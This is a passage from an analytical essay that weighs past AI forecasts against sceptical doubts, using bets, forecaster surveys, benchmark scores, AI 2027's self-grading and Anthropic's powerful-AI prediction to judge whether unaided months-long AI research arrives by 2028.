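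Investors may also not have thought about AI in this way. Those who have might lack the money to move a huge market, or the patience to wait decades for a trade to pay off. Some people might also save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI or expect the gains to go to others, and that saving would push interest rates down.

Low interest rates, like slow economic growth, are weak evidence against A, because AI systems could do months-long research inside a few companies years before most people got richer.

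### What remains to be shown after a bet is won

In April 2022, before his wager with Caplan, Barnett took the sceptical side of a bet. He and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that AI would reach at most one of several milestones by the start of 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, these included scoring over 80% on every part of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and over 90% on a set of mathematics problems. The two men conceded early and paid. One of them said there that their timelines had been too long, and that they hadn't noticed that past trends implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

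Suppose people bet against a trend in AI test scores and give themselves a 60% chance of winning, while someone extending the trend would give them 10%. If they lose, that result was 90% likely on the trend forecast and 40% likely on their own, so it favours the trend by 2.25 to 1. But all of that evidence comes from the test scores, which would have been the same if nobody had bet. The bet shows only that both sides committed themselves beforehand, which makes it harder for the losers to say they expected the result all along. Someone who has already counted the scores as evidence shouldn't count the bet as well.

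Losing a bet on a substitute for A, such as an Olympiad gold medal, might raise the referee's probability of A, but he can still reasonably ask to see A itself. An Olympiad lasts nine hours over two days and uses problems that somebody has already solved, so it leaves out much of what makes research hard.

The referee and the forecaster could avoid this problem by betting on A directly. They might agree that independent judges will choose several three-month projects, that nobody may help the AI once it starts, and that experts who don't know who did the work will assess the results. If she gives A a 20% chance and he gives it 1%, she could stake $10 against his $90. She would then expect to gain $10 on average, and he would expect to gain $9.

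If A happened, an observer who had trusted the two equally should become about 95% confident in the forecaster over the referee, because she had thought A 20 times as likely as he did. If A didn't happen, the observer should be only 55% confident in the referee over the forecaster, because she had also thought A unlikely. A's not happening by the deadline would therefore be a poor reason to ignore her next forecast. If A happened under those terms, it would be the demonstration the referee had asked for, and he couldn't reasonably ask for more proof of A, though he could still doubt B.

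## How past forecasts and past doubts have fared

Nobody will know until the end of 2028 whether A (unaided months-long AI research by then) comes true, but many earlier AI forecasts can already be checked. The forecaster often cites tests that AI systems passed years earlier than expected, and the referee often cites broken promises of human-level AI. There are plenty of both, so a fair comparison depends on how the cases are chosen.

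### Choosing which predictions to count

*2025 in AI predictions* (2025) graded 12 predictions about that year, most of them from well-known people in AI. One was right, one was partly right, one underestimated AI, and nine overestimated it. One person, for example, predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, but the best model got about 37%. The grader called the list a convenience sample and warned that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI.

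A survey about the same year gives a different impression. 421 people answered a fixed list of questions, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
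| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The organisers found most of the respondents through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Despite these high expectations, on four of the five tests AI systems did at least as well as the median respondent had predicted.

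The survey is the better evidence, because its organisers fixed the questions beforehand and counted every answer. People who pick forecasts afterwards can make either side look good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised a 2021 forecast about the years up to 2026 by Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario. He got a great deal right, and two of the misses the post lists were events that came sooner than he expected. But people remember that forecast because it did well, and the blog's author had helped to write *AI 2027*.

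People who demand proof are also hard to grade, because someone who says only that a claim hasn't been shown has predicted nothing. Only doubters who gave a number or a date have a record. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027, so it can't be graded for another year.

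### Where doubters expected too little

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 172 questions, and 38 of them have now been settled. Four were about tests of AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
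| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because they all depended largely on how fast language models improved. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore greatly overstates the evidence for the experts.

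The tournament's experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results alone don't show that experts who expect rapid progress deserve more trust.

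Experts in the Institute's later surveys have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

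A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI systems had already solved. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in general would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The improvement is therefore probably real, but 15 problems are too few to give a reliable estimate of its size.

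*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that experts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Their median forecast for the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at the same reliability was 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, or about nine months even at the old pace of 196 days per doubling.

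The same experts forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, if it arrives this century. Their short-range forecasts have been too low, which gives some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. But they defined AGI as outperforming a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An expert could badly misjudge how AI will do on a software test and still be right that AGI will take decades.

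### FrontierMath from 5% to 98%

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the problems can take experts weeks. When Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%.

On 9 May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the best score by the end of the year would most likely be between 60% and 80%, and they gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a version of the test that Epoch AI had corrected in the meantime. The traders expected too little even though they weren't demanding proof, could see recent scores, and were forecasting less than eight months ahead. Part of their caution may have been sound, because faulty problems limit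 the score that even a perfect mathematician can get, and the market was to settle on the corrected set.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI uses for testing, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen. A higher score on the 28 would have been a good reason for suspicion. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says the difference isn't statistically significant, so it proves little, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI's access raised the score.

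A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement, and a harder test has to replace it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) offers as a replacement 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system gets $300 of computing to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

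The same model can thus be cited as scoring 98% or 3%, depending on the test. Both problems it solved on the new test had been open until then, and referees were quoting similarly low figures for Tier 4 in 2025. It is reasonable to guess that scores on the new test will rise as they did on the old one, but this isn't certain, because every Tier 4 problem had a known solution, while some of the 68 may remain unsolved for a very long time.

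### Where forecasters expected too much

In 1958 two founders of AI research, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill had told the British government's research council that the field had failed to deliver what it had promised, and funding fell.

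Simon and Newell knew the subject as well as anyone, and their forecasts were badly wrong. Those errors are less useful as evidence against trend extrapolation, because the two had only a handful of early programs to reason from and no long series of measurements.

*AI 2027* did have measurements. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimates how fast reality moved compared with the scenario for each numerical prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule. The overall figure was about 0.65. At that rate, something the scenario placed in December 2026, 20 months after its publication in April 2025, would take about 31 months and arrive in November 2027.

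Individual results varied widely around the overall figure. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue came in slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, or 0.66 times the pace of the line they had published, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category.

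In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Some of that rise may come from the group's decision to drop the older predictions, including the missed software test. The group also listed clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had described it doing, and Americans were no more worried about AI than before on the survey the group had chosen.

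This grading was not independent of the scenario, though the figures are published in a spreadsheet for others to check. Taken at face value, 0.65 or 0.75 means that the scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but the actual pace was much nearer to the scenario's than to a standstill. It isn't clear that anyone was overconfident. In an interview on AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and about half of all outcomes should be slower than a median forecast. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 their model produced, because he suspected the model had flaws he didn't know about. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

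### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone on tasks for days or weeks. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposes a test for the forecast. It takes the definition to imply at least that AI systems could carry on AI research without people, and it counts the forecast as failed if they clearly can't by the start of July 2027. It puts the chance that the forecast comes true at about 6%.

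According to the analysis, if Anthropic were right, then by September 2026 AI systems would usually complete engineering tasks inside the company that take a decent engineer many months. By December, they would have taken over research engineering altogether.

In the autumn of 2026, the leading systems had a time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, on METR's tasks. Redwood suggested halving such figures to allow for the messier work inside a company, which gives 20 hours. Three months of work is about 500 hours, which is 25 times as long, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's recent pace, those doublings would take about 17 months, so the milestone forecast for September 2026 would arrive around February 2028.

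On another measure, Anthropic seemed to be ahead of the timeline. In the timeline, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026 and almost three times as fast in June. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April, their average estimate was a fourfold speed-up in coding. But people judge their own speed-up badly. METR's controlled trial with early 2025 tools found that programmers took longer when they were allowed AI, and a later study found that they were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with it. METR thinks the later result is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it.

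As of December 2026, Anthropic's forecast hasn't come true, but its deadline hasn't passed. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if progress from added computing power continued for "only a year or two longer", which would mean until mid-2027 or mid-2028. The later date is more than a year beyond the original window. People also disagree about whether such AI is still to come. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, published on 3 December, says that talk of AGI may be premature and that many chief executives think it is already here.

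If Anthropic meant about a 50% chance, as Redwood supposed, the failure of its prediction would favour Redwood's 6% estimate by only 0.94 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. Redwood's analysis also underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on METR's tests. It extrapolated METR's trend to horizons of 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026, but a model had passed both by May. Redwood's doubt about powerful AI nevertheless looks right so far.

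Amodei's best-known missed forecast is similar. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen, at least in any sense that mattered, but by June 2026 he could write that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies, which few people would have believed in 2024. For someone preparing for the change, a forecast that is a year early is a much smaller mistake than one that never comes true.

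### Dates that move

Sceptics often complain that the date for human-level AI keeps receding, and on Metaculus it recently did. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), forecasters on the site early in 2026 expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028. By late July, the site's date was August 2028, so the event was still about two years away after five months.

Over the same months, though, the site's date for the more demanding "general AI" moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032. Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts in both directions. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term to mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using it.

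Forecasters should change their predicted dates when they learn something new. Revisions are a bad sign only if they always go in the same direction, because the forecaster could then have predicted the next one and made it already. Five months of forecasts on one Metaculus question are not enough to show such a pattern.

The wording of a question can shift a forecast date far more than news does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The median forecast for full automation of every occupation was 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same.

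### Two simple rules that beat most people

The Forecasting Research Institute scored two mechanical rules alongside the participants in the 2022 tournament. One rule assumed that nothing would change, which is roughly equivalent to treating a claim as false until someone proves it. The other assumed that the current trend would continue. Neither superforecasters nor domain experts individually beat either rule. The median of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

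Both rules did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. But assuming no change would have failed completely on the four AI tests. The referee's default works for most questions about the world but has worked very badly for scores on AI tests.

Extrapolation depends on choosing the right trend. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model of when AI might transform the economy. According to Scott Alexander's later review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Her figure came mainly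 from one study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains, and methods improved much faster on the hardest problems.

The revenue forecasts for 2025 show the same limitation. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. They started from an outdated figure, but even tripling the correct one gives only $19.2 billion, below the actual $30.4 billion.

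### Recent evidence about A

The most striking figure for A comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would reach 100% in February 2028. But two data points are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic also used its own models to do the rating, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads, so A could be false even if the reported share reached 100%.

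OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company says that people direct it and still set the research priorities. Also in September, more than 20 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper noting that, according to some tentative extrapolations, months-long research projects will be automated by mid-2028, which is within A's deadline. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that are trying to automate such projects, so they have better information but also an interest in the answer.

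All of this is evidence that systems do more of the work under direction. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that expected AI to do the work of AI researchers by 2027. It found in mid-2026 that agents were strong at coding but that autonomous research from start to finish "remains undemonstrated", so the referee can still make that objection.

How soon that might change depends a great deal on which speed-up figure one believes. AI Futures Project now forecasts the automated coder with a simple model. If U is how many times faster AI makes programmers, then U − 1 is the gain, and the model assumes that the gain doubles every D months until U reaches a target:

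months remaining = D × log₂[(U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median figures are a speed-up of 2 today, a target of 20, and a gain (the speed-up minus 1) that doubles every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the target is reached in May 2028. Starting from the fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives September 2027, and starting from METR's lowest figure of 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. A forecaster and a referee could therefore agree on the model but, by starting from different speed-ups, put the event on opposite sides of A's deadline. An automated coder would also fall short of what A requires, because someone would still have to decide what to investigate.

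AI Futures Project finds it encouraging that two other methods, based on revenue and on time horizons, give similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and they admit they may have leaned towards the answers they already expected.

### Almost no record for B

Past forecasts are much less useful for judging whether B (much faster AI progress) would follow from A, because nobody can score a forecast about what follows from A until A happens. For example, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, given various hypothetical test results.

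The nearest available evidence is about partial automation. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic was also 1.9, but it measured how fast models were improving on tests, and some economists attribute much of that improvement to spending. The AI Futures Project expects that doubling coding speed would speed up research by much less, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

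These figures fall some way short of "several times faster", as you'd expect while people still do much of the research. They can't show what would happen once people no longer had to do it. A minister who wants to know about B should give almost no weight to the excellent record of people who extrapolated test scores.

Since August 2026, AI Futures Project's forecasts have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them harder to grade. If a government slows the industry and the automated coder arrives late, the group can say that the condition wasn't met. The condition sensibly separates a question about technology from one about politics, but it needs an agreed test of whether anyone slowed development. Claim A has no such exception, so it is false if a slowdown delays the research past 2028.

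### Why a good record doesn't settle the next claim

Extending a measured trend by a year or two has produced better forecasts than most individuals' judgement, and for AI these forecasts have been too low at least as often as too high. Skeptics have done better when they doubted claims that went beyond the measurements, such as the prediction on the 2025 list that one new AI agent would replace half of all white-collar workers within six months.

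The part of claim A that says AI systems will handle projects months long is close to an extrapolation. The part that says they will do so without human help goes beyond what the tests measure. People who expect AGI late don't necessarily disagree with the first part. Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differs from Lifland mainly in how much he thinks benchmarks reveal. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so their scores were no reason to prefer either group's long-run view. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

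So the referee could group A with the 12 public predictions about 2025, of which one or two came true, and start with a probability of around 10%. The forecaster could group it with the five test scores that year, four of which reached the median forecast, and start at 80%. Both would be citing real predictions that were stated in advance and honestly graded. The grades don't show which class A belongs to, so whoever relies on one of the classes has to give a reason for choosing it.
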